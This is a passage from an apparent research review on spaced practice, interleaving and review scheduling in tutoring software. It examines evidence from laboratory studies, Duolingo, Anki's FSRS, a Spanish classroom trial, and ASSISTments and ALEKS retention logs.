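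One explanation is that with a longer gap, the student forgets more before the second session and may not recover all of it, but what she does recover lasts longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a one-day gap she leaves the second session knowing 90 percent of the material and then loses 1 percent of what remains each day. After a one-month gap, she leaves knowing only 70 percent but loses just 0.3 percent of what remains each day. On a test ten days after the second session, she would score 81 percent with the short gap and 68 percent with the long one. After six months, she would score 15 percent with the short gap and 41 percent with the long one, because the slower forgetting would have more than offset the lower starting point.

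Rohrer and Pashler found that too short a gap between practice sessions harmed later memory more than too long a gap. This is a problem for a mastery rule that a student can satisfy in one sitting, because all her practice then falls within a few minutes. Review software tries to avoid this by scheduling each item to appear again later.

### Mixing different kinds of problem

Mathematics textbooks usually follow a lesson with a set of problems on that lesson alone, which researchers call blocked practice. In interleaved practice, students work problems from several lessons in mixed order. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor compared the two in 2007 by teaching college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. The formulas are easy to confuse. For example, a spheroid has the volume 4πr²h/3 and a spherical cone 2πr²h/3. As Soderstrom and Bjork recount, one group worked four problems on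 each solid before starting the next, and the other worked the problems in random order. The blocked group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group scored about three times as high a week later.

In a block, the student only has to put new numbers into the formula she has just used. In a mixed set, she must first work out which formula applies to the solid, as she must on the test.

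How much mixing appears to help also depends on the final test. In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned three sequences for knocking over small barriers, with 18 tries at each. Those who practised in blocks were faster throughout practice than those who mixed the sequences. Bjork and Bjork report in *The Myth that Blocking One's Study or Practice by Topic or Skill Enhances Learning* (2019) that ten days later the blocked group did far worse than the mixed group on a mixed test, but the two groups were almost equal on a blocked test. A tutor's quiz on adding fractions is usually blocked too, so it could miss most of such a difference even if the student took it ten days later.

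Rohrer and colleagues later tested interleaving in 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida, with 787 students. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2016), classes were randomly assigned to receive either mostly mixed assignments or the same problems mostly grouped by kind, over about four months. All the students then completed a review assignment and took an unannounced test a month later. The mixed classes scored 61 percent and the others 38 percent, an effect of 0.83 SD. The What Works Clearinghouse's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), a US government review, rates the trial as meeting its standards without reservations, partly because few classes dropped out. But the researchers wrote the test themselves, and effects on such tests tend to be larger than on outside examinations.

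A larger replication has so far found a much smaller effect. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* gives preliminary results from 2026 for 813 students in 51 classes across eight school districts, who worked through mixed or blocked assignments in ASSISTments. Four weeks after the last assignment, the mixed classes scored 0.18 SD higher, just short of statistical significance. That is about a fifth of the Florida effect, on a test that one of the original researchers helped to write. The replication lasts a full year instead of half a year and covers more varied schools. A third group of students is still to come, so the estimate may change, but for now it is probably the better guide to what a school could expect from mixing problems in a tutor.

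### Why difficulty might help

Bayesian knowledge tracing keeps one number for each skill, while the theory that Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992 uses two, retrieval strength and storage strength. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, and it determines current performance. Storage strength is how firmly the knowledge is connected to the rest of what the person knows. It doesn't affect current performance directly, but it makes retrieval strength rise faster with practice and fall more slowly without it. The Bjorks assume that people never lose storage strength, only access to what they have stored.

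They also assume that practice adds less storage strength when retrieval strength is already high. When a student adds her third pair of fractions in a row, she still has the method in mind from the second, so she gets the answer right but gains little. If she tries the same problem a week later, she has to reconstruct the method. She is more likely to make a mistake, but she gains more if she succeeds. Robert Bjork calls conditions like this delay "desirable difficulties". They include spacing, retrieval practice and varied problems, as long as the student can overcome the difficulty.

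This account's weakness is that nobody can observe storage strength. Researchers infer it from later performance, which it is also supposed to explain. The theory therefore gives a designer little help in predicting whether a week's gap will be a desirable difficulty or just long enough for learners to forget everything.

Roediger and Karpicke consider a simpler explanation for some of the results, that people do best on a test when they have practised what it demands. Their final test asked students to write down a passage from memory, which the students who reread it had never practised. But the match between practice and test can't be the whole explanation. In a 2007 experiment by Kang, McDermott and Roediger, practice with short-answer questions was more useful than practice with multiple-choice questions, even when the final test was multiple choice.

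In another family of theories, a memory becomes attached to cues around the learner, such as the room, the previous problem or the topic of the week. Practice in one sitting attaches it to one set of cues, which may be gone by the time of the test. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which people studied 40 words twice, three hours apart, and later took a test in an unfamiliar room. Those who had studied in two different rooms recalled about 21 percent more words than those who had used the same room twice. Cues could also help explain why longer delays before a test call for longer gaps between practice sessions, since a test six months away will share fewer cues with today's lesson.

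In a review of spacing and interleaving, Ouhao Chen and coauthors (2021) argue that the two help for different reasons. Spacing may help because continuous work uses up working memory, the small amount of information a person can handle at once, and a pause lets it recover. Rohrer and Pashler also think interleaving has its own cause, which is that students learn to tell which method a problem calls for. If students mainly need a rest, any break between fractions problems will do, but if they need to learn to tell methods apart, the tutor should put fraction addition next to fraction multiplication, where students are likely to confuse them.

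### What learners think of it

In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, students rated how well they would remember a passage in a week, on a scale from 1 to 7, before they took the final test. Those who had recalled the passage three times gave an average rating of 4.0. Those who had only read it gave a higher average rating, 4.8, but went on to remember the least.

People can still misjudge which kind of practice helped them after they take a test. Bjork and Bjork describe a 2008 study by Kornell and Bjork in which people learned the styles of 12 artists by studying six landscapes by each. Some artists' paintings were shown together in a block, while others were mixed with paintings by different artists. The participants then tried to name the artists of paintings they had not seen before. About 78 percent did better on the artists whose work had been mixed. Asked afterwards which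 arrangement had helped more, 78 percent said that blocking had been as good or better.

In later experiments, researchers tried to change this belief. In one, they told participants that 90 percent of people do better with mixing, but 60 percent of participants still said that blocking had been at least as good for them. In another, participants saw their own scores. Of the 45 who had done better with mixed paintings, 58 percent said those artists were easier. Of the 20 who had done better with blocked paintings, 80 percent credited the blocking.

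People also seem to ignore forgetting when they judge their own learning. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which three groups studied word pairs and predicted how many they would recall immediately, after a day or after a week. The three groups made about the same predictions, though actual recall fell steeply with the delay.

The same error affects how satisfied people are with their training. When the British postal service taught its workers to type postcodes, those who spread their practice over more days remembered the keystrokes better. They were also less satisfied with the training, because they felt they were falling behind colleagues who practised for more hours a day. They did need more days to reach any given speed.

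A company that asks students to rate two versions of its tutor may therefore get the same wrong answer from the ratings as from the practice scores. Managers might take agreement between the two measures as confirmation, when both could reflect how easy the practice was. Students who can choose between tutors may also leave the one that makes them struggle.

### Where difficulty does not help

Kornell and Bjork had expected blocking to work better in their painting experiment. The psychologist Ernst Rothkopf had told them that "spacing is the friend of recall, but the enemy of induction", meaning that people find a common pattern more easily when they see the examples together. The painting results contradicted this, but the researchers were able to devise a different task that supported Rothkopf's claim. Participants had to find one word that fits before "cracker", "wood", "side", "ant"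 and "truck". The answer, "fire", is very hard to find when the clues are mixed with clues to other puzzles. In that experiment, people who saw each puzzle's clues together remembered more of the answers.

Bjork and Bjork also cite experiments by Carvalho and Goldstone on categories of abstract shapes. Blocking tended to help when it was hard to find what the members of a category had in common, and mixing helped when it was hard to tell categories apart. A student new to fractions first has to see that every addition problem needs a common denominator, which suggests starting with a few problems of one kind. In another experiment with the paintings, starting in blocks and then mixing worked about as well as mixing throughout. In *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Rohrer and Hartwig (2023) recommend mixing most of the problems in a math course but grant that some blocked practice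 may help with a new skill.

Retrieval practice can also fail if the student has nothing to retrieve. Roediger and Karpicke's students could recall about 70 percent of a passage on their first attempt, and the researchers suspected that the benefit depends on a fairly high success rate. In *Optimizing Learning Efficiency* (2025), Cao, Yan and colleagues tested a related problem that arises when study time is short. Most spacing experiments keep the number of repetitions equal and let the wider schedule take longer. Cao and colleagues instead fixed the session at 72 trials, so a word could come back often or at wide intervals, but not both. Across two experiments, nearly 1,600 people learned 12 Indonesian words, seeing each one two to six times.

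More repetitions at shorter intervals gave better results. In the first experiment, each extra repetition raised final test scores by about 9 points for easy words and 14 for hard ones. But the final test came about two minutes after practice, when close repetition usually looks best, so the experiment doesn't show which schedule would have produced better scores a month later. It does suggest that a tutor should not space practice so widely that the student never learns the material.

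Many studies have found that beginners learn more from studying worked examples than from solving problems themselves, which seems to contradict the research on retrieval practice. Some researchers have suggested that examples suit complex material and retrieval suits simple material, but others reply that retrieval also helps people learn complex texts. Carvalho, Rachatasumrit and Koedinger (2022), in *Learning depends on knowledge*, propose that the kind of knowledge matters more than its complexity. Recalling a fact strengthens the memory of it, but a student learning a procedure first has to notice which features of a problem matter, and worked examples show those features.

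Researchers used the areas of four shapes to test whether the best mix of exercises and examples depends on what people are learning. Some participants had to learn the formulas, and others had to learn to calculate areas. For each shape, everyone saw an example, then either did three exercises or did an exercise, saw another example and did a second exercise. As predicted, extra exercises worked relatively better for the formulas and extra examples for the calculations. The final test came after only 30 trivia questions, so the advantage of examples may not last. Participants also received no feedback on their exercises, and a tutor that corrects each step might make exercises more useful to beginners than they were here.

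### From word lists to understanding

Much of the evidence for spacing concerns simple material. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) covers 839 comparisons from 317 experiments, all on recalling verbal material such as words. Rohrer and Taylor (2006) saw reason to doubt that spacing would help as much with mathematics, because earlier research had found smaller spacing effects on complex tasks, such as puzzles, than on word lists.

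They also found a flaw in three mathematics experiments that other researchers had cited as evidence for spacing. The students who spaced their practice had a shorter wait between their last session and the test. For example, if one group has its second session after 1 day and another after 14 days, and both take the test on day 21, the first group has gone 20 days without practice and the second only 7. The second group would probably do better even if spacing had no effect. The experiment on letter arrangements did not have this flaw, and its 25-point advantage for spacing suggests that the benefit extends to mathematical procedures.

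A student can carry out a procedure without understanding it, though. In Matlen's trial, the test questions had the same structure as the review problems, so a student could do well by recognising the type and remembering the steps. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a more demanding experiment, in which people learned to find faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on more varied problems made more errors during training but later solved more problems they had never seen.

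## Trials of review schedules built to fight forgetting

Spacing helps only if the student returns to old material, and a student who has learned several hundred words or skills can't easily keep track of what is due. A review scheduler keeps track for her. In a well-known paper version, which Sebastian Leitner described in 1972, the student sorts flashcards into five boxes and reviews each box on its own schedule, every 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days. A card she remembers moves up to a box she reviews less often, and a card she forgets moves back to one she reviews more often.

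The language-learning app Duolingo used a variant of Leitner's boxes when it launched. It showed each student a strength meter for every group of words, and the meter ran down until the student practised again. Students complained that the meters didn't match what they had learned. *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning* (Settles and Meeder, 2016) describes half-life regression, which replaced the Leitner variant and estimates how quickly each student will forget each word.

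### Memory as a half-life

The method assumes that memory decays the way a radioactive substance does:

recall probability = 2^(−elapsed time / half-life)

If a word has a half-life of 8 days for a student, she has a 71 percent chance of recalling it 4 days after she last practised it, 50 percent after 8 days and 12.5 percent after 24. The program must test her 1.2 days after she last practised the word to reach her just as the chance falls to 90 percent.

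The half-life depends on a student's record with the word. In Leitner's scheme, the half-life in days is, in effect, 2 raised to the power of her correct answers minus her errors. Five correct answers and two errors give 2³, or 8 days. Another correct answer doubles that to 16, and another error halves it to 4. Half-life regression keeps the formula but uses the app's logs to estimate how much each answer should count. Its first version also had a separate weight for each of about 20,000 word forms. For learners of English, "camera" had a weight of 0.77 and "writing" a weight of −0.81, so a student with the same record on both would have a half-life about three times as long for "camera".

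The program calculates half-lives from practice sessions because they can't be observed directly. If a student gets a word right four times out of five after a gap of 4.7 days, the formula gives a half-life of 14.6 days. Settles and Meeder looked for the weights whose predictions best matched both the recall rates and these calculated half-lives.

The model counts a student's past answers but ignores when she gave them. Six correct answers in one evening lengthen the half-life as much as six spread over a month, so the model accounts for forgetting but not for the benefit of spacing.

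### Three meanings of "retention" at Duolingo

Settles and Meeder first tested how well their model, half-life regression, predicted whether students would remember words, using 12.9 million records from two weeks of Duolingo practice. They fitted the model to the first 90 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. Students recalled words about 86 percent of the time, and predicting that average for every word gave a typical error of 0.175. The Leitner system's error was higher, at 0.235, while half-life regression's was 0.128.

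Choosing which words to review instead requires ranking them from best remembered to worst. On AUC, which measures this ranking and where random guessing scores 0.5, half-life regression scored 0.538 and Leitner 0.542. Settles and Meeder attribute the low scores partly to students recalling most words. Even so, half-life regression improved the meters considerably but was no better than Leitner at identifying the words a student had forgotten.

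Settles and Meeder measured retention in the app-business sense, as the share of students who did an activity one day and returned to do it again the next. Their first randomized experiment compared half-life regression with Leitner for six weeks, with just under a million students. Daily retention for practice sessions was 7.3 percent lower with half-life regression, while the changes for new lessons and for activity overall were too small to distinguish from chance. Settles and Meeder took the drop as a good sign, because many students had said they practised only to keep their meters full. That may be right, but students who review less may also forget more.

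Some months later, students noticed that the meters for certain words ran down quickly however often they practised. The model's separate weights for word forms, some of them strongly negative, caused this. In a second experiment, with 3.3 million students over two weeks, Duolingo compared the model with and without these weights. Removing them raised daily retention by 9.5 percent for practice, 1.7 percent for lessons and 12.0 percent for any activity, which included posting in the forums. The 12 percent is a gain over an earlier version of half-life regression that had annoyed students, not over the Leitner system, though the paper's abstract gives it as the gain from half-life regression.

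Neither experiment's reported results include a test of what students knew. Davis, Kizilcec and colleagues (2018) write in *The Half-Life of MOOC Knowledge* that Duolingo's system "significantly improves learners' memory", but the experiments measured whether people returned to the app. Students who return every day get spaced practice, so they may well remember more. But Duolingo could also get students to return more often by making the meter more pleasant to look at.

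### From a forecast to a date

A forecast of memory doesn't by itself settle when to review. The simplest rule is to wait until the chance of recall falls to some threshold. Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, instead worked out the best schedule mathematically. They assumed that a student pays a penalty at every moment for what she may have forgotten and for how often she has to review:

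penalty = ½(1 − m)² + ½qu²

Here m is her chance of recalling the word, u is the rate of reviews and q sets how costly reviews are. Over time, the total penalty is smallest when

u = (1 − m)/√q

The rate of reviews should therefore be proportional to the chance that she has forgotten the word. If the designer sets q so that a completely forgotten word comes up once every two days on average, a word with a 90 percent chance of recall comes up at a rate of once in 20 days, and one with a 40 percent chance at a rate of about once in three. The algorithm, called Memorize, draws the actual review times at random from these rates. A correct answer slows the estimated forgetting by a fixed proportion, and an error speeds it up.

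The proof holds only if memory works as the model assumes. In the model, a correct answer slows forgetting by the same proportion whether it comes a minute or a week after the last one, which contradicts the laboratory research. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the assumption because the mathematics becomes very hard without it and dropping it didn't improve predictions on Duolingo's data. They also assume that reviewing one word has no effect on any other.

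No student in Tabibian and colleagues' study used Memorize. Duolingo suggested review times, students often ignored them, and some of the resulting patterns resembled what Memorize would have chosen. The researchers picked out the students' review histories for individual words that came closest to each of three schedules (Memorize, a constant review rate and a threshold rule), then compared how fast students had forgotten the words by the last review. Forgetting was generally slower in the histories that resembled Memorize. The same was true when they compared words within each of 322 students' records. That rules out the explanation that better students review at better times, but a student's interest in a word could still affect both when she reviews it and how well she remembers it. The data also cover only two weeks. Tabibian and colleagues call for experiments that assign students to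 schedules.

FSRS, the Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler, is an open-source algorithm for the flashcard program Anki. For each card it estimates a difficulty and a stability, which is the number of days until the chance of recall falls to 90 percent. Version 4, which came out in July 2023 according to its developer's *The history of FSRS for Anki*, introduced a forgetting curve based on a power law. With stability S, the chance of recall after t days is

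R = 1/(1 + t/9S)

A card with a stability of 10 days has a 90 percent chance of recall after 10 days, 75 percent after 30 and about 20 percent after a year. A half-life curve that also passes through 90 percent on day 10 gives 73 percent after 30 days but only 2 percent after a year. The student chooses how far the chance of recall should fall before a card is reviewed. For this card, a target of 95 percent means a review after 5 days, 90 percent after 10 and 80 percent after 22.

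Developers compare such algorithms by how well they predict the outcomes of reviews. The Open Spaced Repetition project's *SRS benchmark* uses about 727 million reviews from 10,000 Anki users. A post in an Anki forum thread, *FSRS>=5 is a significant regression for a minority of users*, reports results for a development build of FSRS version 6 on a smaller set of 2,061 users. The build's AUC was 0.71, and within groups of similar reviews, its predictions typically differed from the actual recall rate by about 5 percentage points.

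SuperMemo, which sells a competing program, says the comparisons that favour FSRS are flawed. It argues that AUC and similar measures are the wrong way to judge a scheduler, and promotes its own "Universal Metric". The open-source comparison *fsrs vs sm17* also reports that metric, but warns that a model with access to other models' predictions could be designed to score well on it. The project doesn't consider this a practical danger because anyone can inspect the code and data.

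Both sides are arguing about how accurately algorithms predict recall. Anki's logs record whether a student said she remembered a card on the day she reviewed it, but they can't show what she would have remembered on another schedule. So an algorithm can predict the results of reviews very accurately and still schedule them at poor times.

### A semester of Spanish

*Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review* (Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in an eighth-grade Spanish course near Denver that assigned review schedules at random and tested students later. The 179 students used a flashcard program to practise translating English words and short sentences into Spanish. The class started a new chapter about once a week and used the program for three 20- to 30-minute sessions per chapter. Students first practised the new chapter until they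 had translated everything correctly once, then spent the rest of the session on review.

For each student, the program randomly split each chapter's words among three review schedules and gave each schedule the same number of review questions. One schedule reviewed the current chapter, as students had done when an earlier program let them choose. Another reviewed the previous chapter, a gap of about a week. The personalized schedule chose from all chapters so far, picking the word whose estimated chance of recall was closest to 33 percent.

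These estimates came from a model called DASH, which starts with the student's ability and the word's difficulty and adds the effect of past practice. It counts the student's attempts and correct answers on the word separately over the last hour, day, week and month, and in total. Unlike half-life regression, it can therefore distinguish an evening of cramming from a month of regular practice.

| Review schedule | Average gap between reviews of a word | Score on chapter quizzes | Forgotten in the 28 days after the course |
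|---|---|---|---|
| Current chapter | 0.1 days | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| Previous chapter | 1.7 days | 87.2% | 17.1% |
| Personalized | 4.7 days | 88.1% | 15.7% |

The current-chapter schedule produced the best quiz scores but the worst results on both final exams. On the second exam, four weeks after the first, students recalled 16.5 percent more words from the personalized schedule than from the current-chapter schedule, and 10.0 percent more than from the previous-chapter schedule. Davis and colleagues report that students recalled 60 percent of the words from the personalized schedule and just over 50 percent from the current-chapter schedule. Compared with the current-chapter schedule, personalized review lowered weekly quiz scores by about 1 point and raised recall a month after the course by about 8 points.

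The chapter 8 quiz came out differently because the teacher mostly asked about chapter 7, the previous week's material. Words on the previous-chapter schedule scored highest, at 76.1 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for personalized review and 64.2 percent for the current-chapter schedule.

Lindsey and colleagues concede that the trial doesn't isolate the benefit of personalization. The personalized schedule was the only one that regularly went back more than one chapter, so some of its lead may have come from reviewing older words. The researchers doubt that reviewing old words indiscriminately would have worked as well, because there were far too many to review in the time available. A fourth schedule that picked old words at random would have shown how much personalization added.

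The exams used the same kind of question as the practice, in the same program. The results are good evidence that students remembered the Spanish for particular words and phrases a month later, but the exams didn't test whether students could follow a conversation or write a paragraph. The difference would matter even more with fractions, because if a flashcard always shows 1/2 + 1/3, a student can learn to answer 5/6 without being able to add any other pair.

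### How much forgetting to allow

Review schedules meant to help students remember can have very different recall targets. The Spanish program aimed for words that students had a one in three chance of recalling, which means they would get about two in three reviews wrong. Anki's FSRS scheduler has a default target of 90 percent, which means they would get about one in ten wrong.

The 33 percent came from simulations of a ten-week course with a fixed amount of review time each week, in which students' memory followed standard models. Different assumptions can favour a different target. *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, a 2020 study, emphasises that response times vary with difficulty. If a student has only 20 minutes, a review that takes her 15 seconds has to teach her more than one that takes 5 to be as good a use of the time.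 A schedule that counts reviews but ignores how long they take can therefore set the wrong level of difficulty.

The target is also a proxy that a designer can hit without teaching students anything more. A company that promised students would recall 90 percent of the cards due each day could keep that promise by quizzing them sooner or by replacing hard cards with easy ones. The 90 percent also applies only on the day of the review. If a student stops reviewing a card with a stability of 10 days, the version 4 formula gives her a 50 percent chance of recalling it 90 days later.

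### Response times

A student who needs nine seconds to answer correctly probably knows the item less well than one who needs two, but scoring answers only as right or wrong hides this difference. ARTS, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, uses response time to set the gaps between reviews, so an item comes back sooner after a slow correct answer than after a fast one.

In 2016 Mettler, Massey and Kellman found that students learned more when ARTS based the gaps between reviews on response times than with fixed gaps or an adaptive system that ignored response times. Many such studies show each item only a few times, so Mettler, Massey and colleagues tested ARTS with a mastery rule in *Comparing Adaptive and Random Spacing Schedules during Learning to Mastery Criteria*. Students retained more with ARTS than with a random order of items, and ARTS kept an advantage in a second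 experiment where mastered items also dropped out of the random schedule. This suggests that the order of practice before mastery still matters in a tutor that already has a mastery rule.

*Benefits of Adaptive Learning Transfer From Typing-Based Learning to Speech-Based Learning* compared a schedule based on response times with a Leitner schedule for learners who spoke their answers aloud. The response-time schedule raised the chance of a correct answer by 10.1 percentage points during study and by 8.3 points on the test. The schedule with higher practice scores therefore also had higher test scores, at least on a test taken directly after studying.

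### Bringing back skills in ASSISTments

A mathematics scheduler has to review a skill with new problems, rather than repeat the same item as a flashcard program does. *Estimating time-related decline from mathematics platform logs* explains that forgetting estimates are appealing because they can give two students with similar scores today different review dates if one is likely to forget faster. In 2012, ASSISTments introduced a simpler system with the same review intervals for every student. As Xiong (2017) describes in *Theory and Practice*, the system tests a student a week after she gets three problems in a row right, then after two more weeks, another month and another two months. If she fails a test, she relearns the skill and retakes the test after the same delay.

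The gaps between reviews grow each time, as in Leitner's boxes, but it isn't clear that growing gaps are better than equal ones. Kang, Lindsey and colleagues (2014) note in *Retrieval practice over the long term* that recent studies had often found no advantage for growing gaps, although most compared the two within a single session.

Xiong tested the system in 2014 with 111 algebra students in New Jersey. All had the same homework, and a random half also got the automatic retests on five of the skills. To fit the retests into six weeks, Xiong scheduled the first for 3 days after a student mastered a skill and the next for 4 days after the student passed the first. Among the 103 students who took both the pre-test and the post-test, scores rose from 28.8 to 41.6 percent with retests and from 29.4 to 34.3 percent without. The gain was about 8 points larger with retests, but Xiong gives no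 significance test for the whole group. The students with retests also got extra practice, so the trial can't separate the benefit of spacing from that of doing more problems.

Students got retests only if they finished the homework, and many didn't. Among those who completed all five skills, the average post-test score was 68.0 percent with retests and 46.3 percent without. This 21.7-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and it comes from comparing 10 students with 19, all of them unusually diligent.

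A later version set the first delay by how quickly a student had mastered the skill. A student who needed three problems waited a week for the first retest, while one who needed more than seven was tested the next day and then had to pass a series of tests at increasing delays. Xiong compared classes that used this version in the summer of 2014 with classes that had done the same assignments in the old version the summer before. On the test given two weeks after students passed the one-week test, those using the new version got 83.4 percent right, compared with 77.2 percent for those using the old one.

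But students reached that test on only 13.6 percent of assignments with the new version, compared with 18.5 percent with the old. The extra tests along the way probably filtered out students who would have done badly. Multiplying these rates by the share of correct answers on the later test shows that 11 percent of all assignments with the new version ended with a correct answer, compared with 14 percent with the old. This doesn't prove the old version better, since the students who dropped out may have remembered the skill, but it makes the 6-point lead weak evidence for the new one.

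### Reviews that learners skip

Students in the Spanish course reviewed in class. Even so, Lindsey said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Students Remember More With Personalized Review, Even After Classes End* "how resistant students generally are to review", because they see it as getting in the way of the week's new material. When people take an online course in their own time, nobody makes them review.

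Davis and colleagues added review questions to a free online geoscience course. From the second week on, a question from an earlier week popped up before each lecture video, and the learner could answer or close it. The program picked questions at random from material the learner had already reached, without a model of memory. Of the 1,047 people who opened the course, half were randomly assigned to get these questions. Everyone got a short weekly lesson on why recalling old material helps.

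The questions made no detectable difference. Seven percent of the learners who got them passed the course, compared with 8 percent of the others. On a quiz two weeks after the course ended, learners who got the questions averaged 6.6 out of 10 and the others averaged 6.2, but only 20 people took it.

Only 102 of the 523 learners in the review group answered any questions, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of using them. Of those 102, 34 percent passed, while almost none of the others did, mostly because learners who were serious about the course were more likely both to answer questions and to pass. To estimate the effect on people who used the questions, Davis and colleagues divided the small difference in pass rates between the two randomized groups by the share who had used them. The result was a fall of about 8 percentage points in the pass rate, but anything from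 a fall of 25 points to a rise of 9 would fit the data.

Learners attempted 69 percent of multiple-choice questions, which took one click, but only 41 percent of those that required calculating and typing a number. When they closed a question without answering, they usually did so within about seven seconds. *Scaling Effective Learning Strategies* (2018), a longer account of the trial, adds that the people who never answered were on average younger and less educated, and more often came from poorer countries.

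Learners also skipped more questions as the material got older. Those who later failed the course skipped half of the questions from the week before and 72 percent of those from five weeks earlier. A scheduler would prioritize these older questions, since learners are most likely to have forgotten the answers.

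## What tutor logs show about students after mastery

When a tutor retests students on skills it has marked as mastered, its logs record how many they can still use. ALEKS does this in "progress assessments", which come up after a student has done a certain amount of work and mix questions from across the course. Most questions require students to work out the answer instead of picking it from a list, though they can also choose "I don't know". ALEKS draws one question in each assessment at random from all the topics in the course and doesn't count it toward the result, so researchers can use it to estimate what students remember.

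### Forgetting curves from ALEKS

In *Forgetting curves and testing effect in an adaptive learning and assessment system*, Matayoshi, Granziol and colleagues (2018) plotted the share of correct answers against the number of days since the student mastered the topic. They used 286,345 assessments whose first question was on a topic at the edge of the student's knowledge, meaning that nothing else she had mastered depended on it. Their fitted curve is roughly

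share correct after t days = 0.55 + 0.25/(1 + t)^0.59

They fitted a similar curve to 72,045 randomly drawn questions on topics that students had learned. The two curves give these figures:

| Days since mastery | Topics at the edge of the student's knowledge | Randomly drawn topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 79% |
| 7 | 62% | 69% |
| 30 | 58% | 66% |
| 60 | 57% | 65% |

Most of the loss comes in the first week. But about a fifth of the answers were wrong on the day of mastery, before anyone had much time to forget. Some of those students probably passed by luck. Others may have relied on the worked example that ALEKS shows before practice.

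The first curve never falls below 55 percent, but it averages many students and topics, so it can't show whether an individual student stops forgetting. It would look much the same if just over half of the skills lasted for good and the rest disappeared within a few weeks. The delays also aren't random, because students reach the next assessment by working through topics. The longest delays probably come from the students who use ALEKS least.

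Students may remember randomly drawn topics better because they use many of them again. A student who goes on to equations with fractions in them has to keep adding fractions. Matayoshi, Uzun and Cosyn studied this effect in *Studying Retrieval Practice in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, using data from almost 4 million students. About two months after mastering a topic, students answered correctly about 64 percent of the time if they had since mastered one topic that built on it, and about 60 percent if they had only answered a test question on it. Stronger students master more follow-on topics, which could explain the difference, so the researchers also compared students who had examples of both kinds. They still concluded that learning a follow-on topic is associated with better retention.

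### Attempts needed to reach mastery

ASSISTments retests students on a fixed schedule, starting a week after they get three problems in a row right. In *Modeling Student Retention in an Environment with Delayed Testing*, Li (2013) analysed these retests, which had produced 287,424 answers from 6,292 students in about seven months. An earlier batch, from 3,422 students, shows how scores on the one-week test varied with the number of problems students had needed to master the skill:

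| Problems needed for mastery | Correct after one week |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | 82% |
| 5–8 | 70% |
| More than 8 | 59% |
| Never mastered the skill | 44% |

The students in the last row took the test because the system at first scheduled it for a week after the homework was due, whether or not they had mastered the skill. Li's summary of the project gives a slightly lower figure, 55 percent, for students who needed more than eight problems.

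A mastery rule treats all the students in the first three rows alike. Bayesian knowledge tracing does too, because once a student's estimate reaches 0.95, it makes no difference whether she needed three problems or thirty.

Some of the slowest students may never have learned the skill. A student who is right half the time and learns nothing needs 14 problems on average to get three in a row. He would then get about half of his retests right, which is close to Li's 55 percent. Because he had been marked as "mastered," that score would look like forgetting even though his ability had not changed.

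The difference between fast and slow students also lasted. On the one-week test, students who had needed three or four problems were 24 points ahead of those who had needed more than eight. On the last test, at least 105 days after mastery, they were still about 15 points ahead. Students had to pass each test to reach the next, so many of the weaker ones had dropped out of the comparison by then. Their absence also raised average scores from the first test to the last, so the increase doesn't show that memory improves with time.

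Li also ran a small pilot that randomly assigned how long students waited for their first retest. In one class, students got 69 percent right after one day, 75 percent after four days and 62 percent after 14, each based on fewer than 100 answers. In another class, the scores after four and ten days were both 79 percent. Li considers the samples too small for these results to be reliable. Some students also logged in only once a week, so a test due after one day could reach them a week late.

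Data from ALEKS show the same pattern. *Deep (Un)Learning* (Matayoshi, Uzun and Cosyn, 2019) analyzed more than 3.3 million assessment questions on recently learned topics in mathematics and chemistry, of which students answered 64 percent correctly. The more steps a student had taken to master a topic, counting both answers and worked explanations, the less likely they were to answer correctly later. Longer sequences tend to come from harder topics and struggling students, so this correlation doesn't show that practice causes forgetting.

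### What best predicts retention

The number of problems needed for mastery, which Li describes as the strongest predictor of retention, was the strongest only among the features added to a basic model. The basic model already accounted for the student, the skill and the difficulty of the question. Its R², a measure of fit from 0 to 1, was 0.373. Adding the number of problems needed raised it to 0.379, and adding a running average of the student's recent answers instead raised it to 0.378. Adding response times did not improve it. The basic model therefore already captured much of the information about the student and the skill that the number of problems provides.

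The number of separate days on which a student had practised added nothing either, although laboratory research on spacing suggests that it should matter and an earlier study of tutor data found that it did. One possible reason for Li's result is that ASSISTments stops students for the day if they haven't mastered a skill after ten problems. Practising on several days may therefore partly indicate that a student was struggling, which would hide any benefit from spacing.

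In ALEKS, the topic itself matters most for predicting whether a student will retain it. Matayoshi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a student would still get a topic right, then shuffled one kind of information at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Before any shuffling, the AUC was 0.68 (0.5 is random guessing). It fell to 0.59 when they shuffled the topics, 0.63 when they shuffled the records of how students had learned them, and 0.64 when they shuffled the delays. Among 1,664 topics with enough data, the share of correct answers ranged from 17 to 92 percent. Designers deciding what students should review could start with the topics that most people forget.

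Wrong answers can also show what kind of mistake a student made. Li checked 50 problems on surface area and found that about 26 percent of the wrong answers gave the volume instead. In 50 problems on the area of a circle, about a quarter of the wrong answers gave the circumference. These students could still carry out a procedure but had picked the wrong one. A practice set on surface area alone would rarely expose that mistake, since every problem in it requires the same method.

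### Students who never reach mastery

A mastery rule is based on the assumption that every student will master a skill with enough practice. Some students keep practising without mastering it, which Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named "wheel-spinning" in 2013, like a car stuck in mud. Wan and Beck, in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, give the definition as ten practice opportunities on a skill without mastery. They report that Beck and Gong found it in 31 percent of student-skill pairs in the Cognitive Algebra Tutor and 38 percent in ASSISTments. A student-skill pair is one student's work on one skill, so a student who practises 20 skills counts 20 times.

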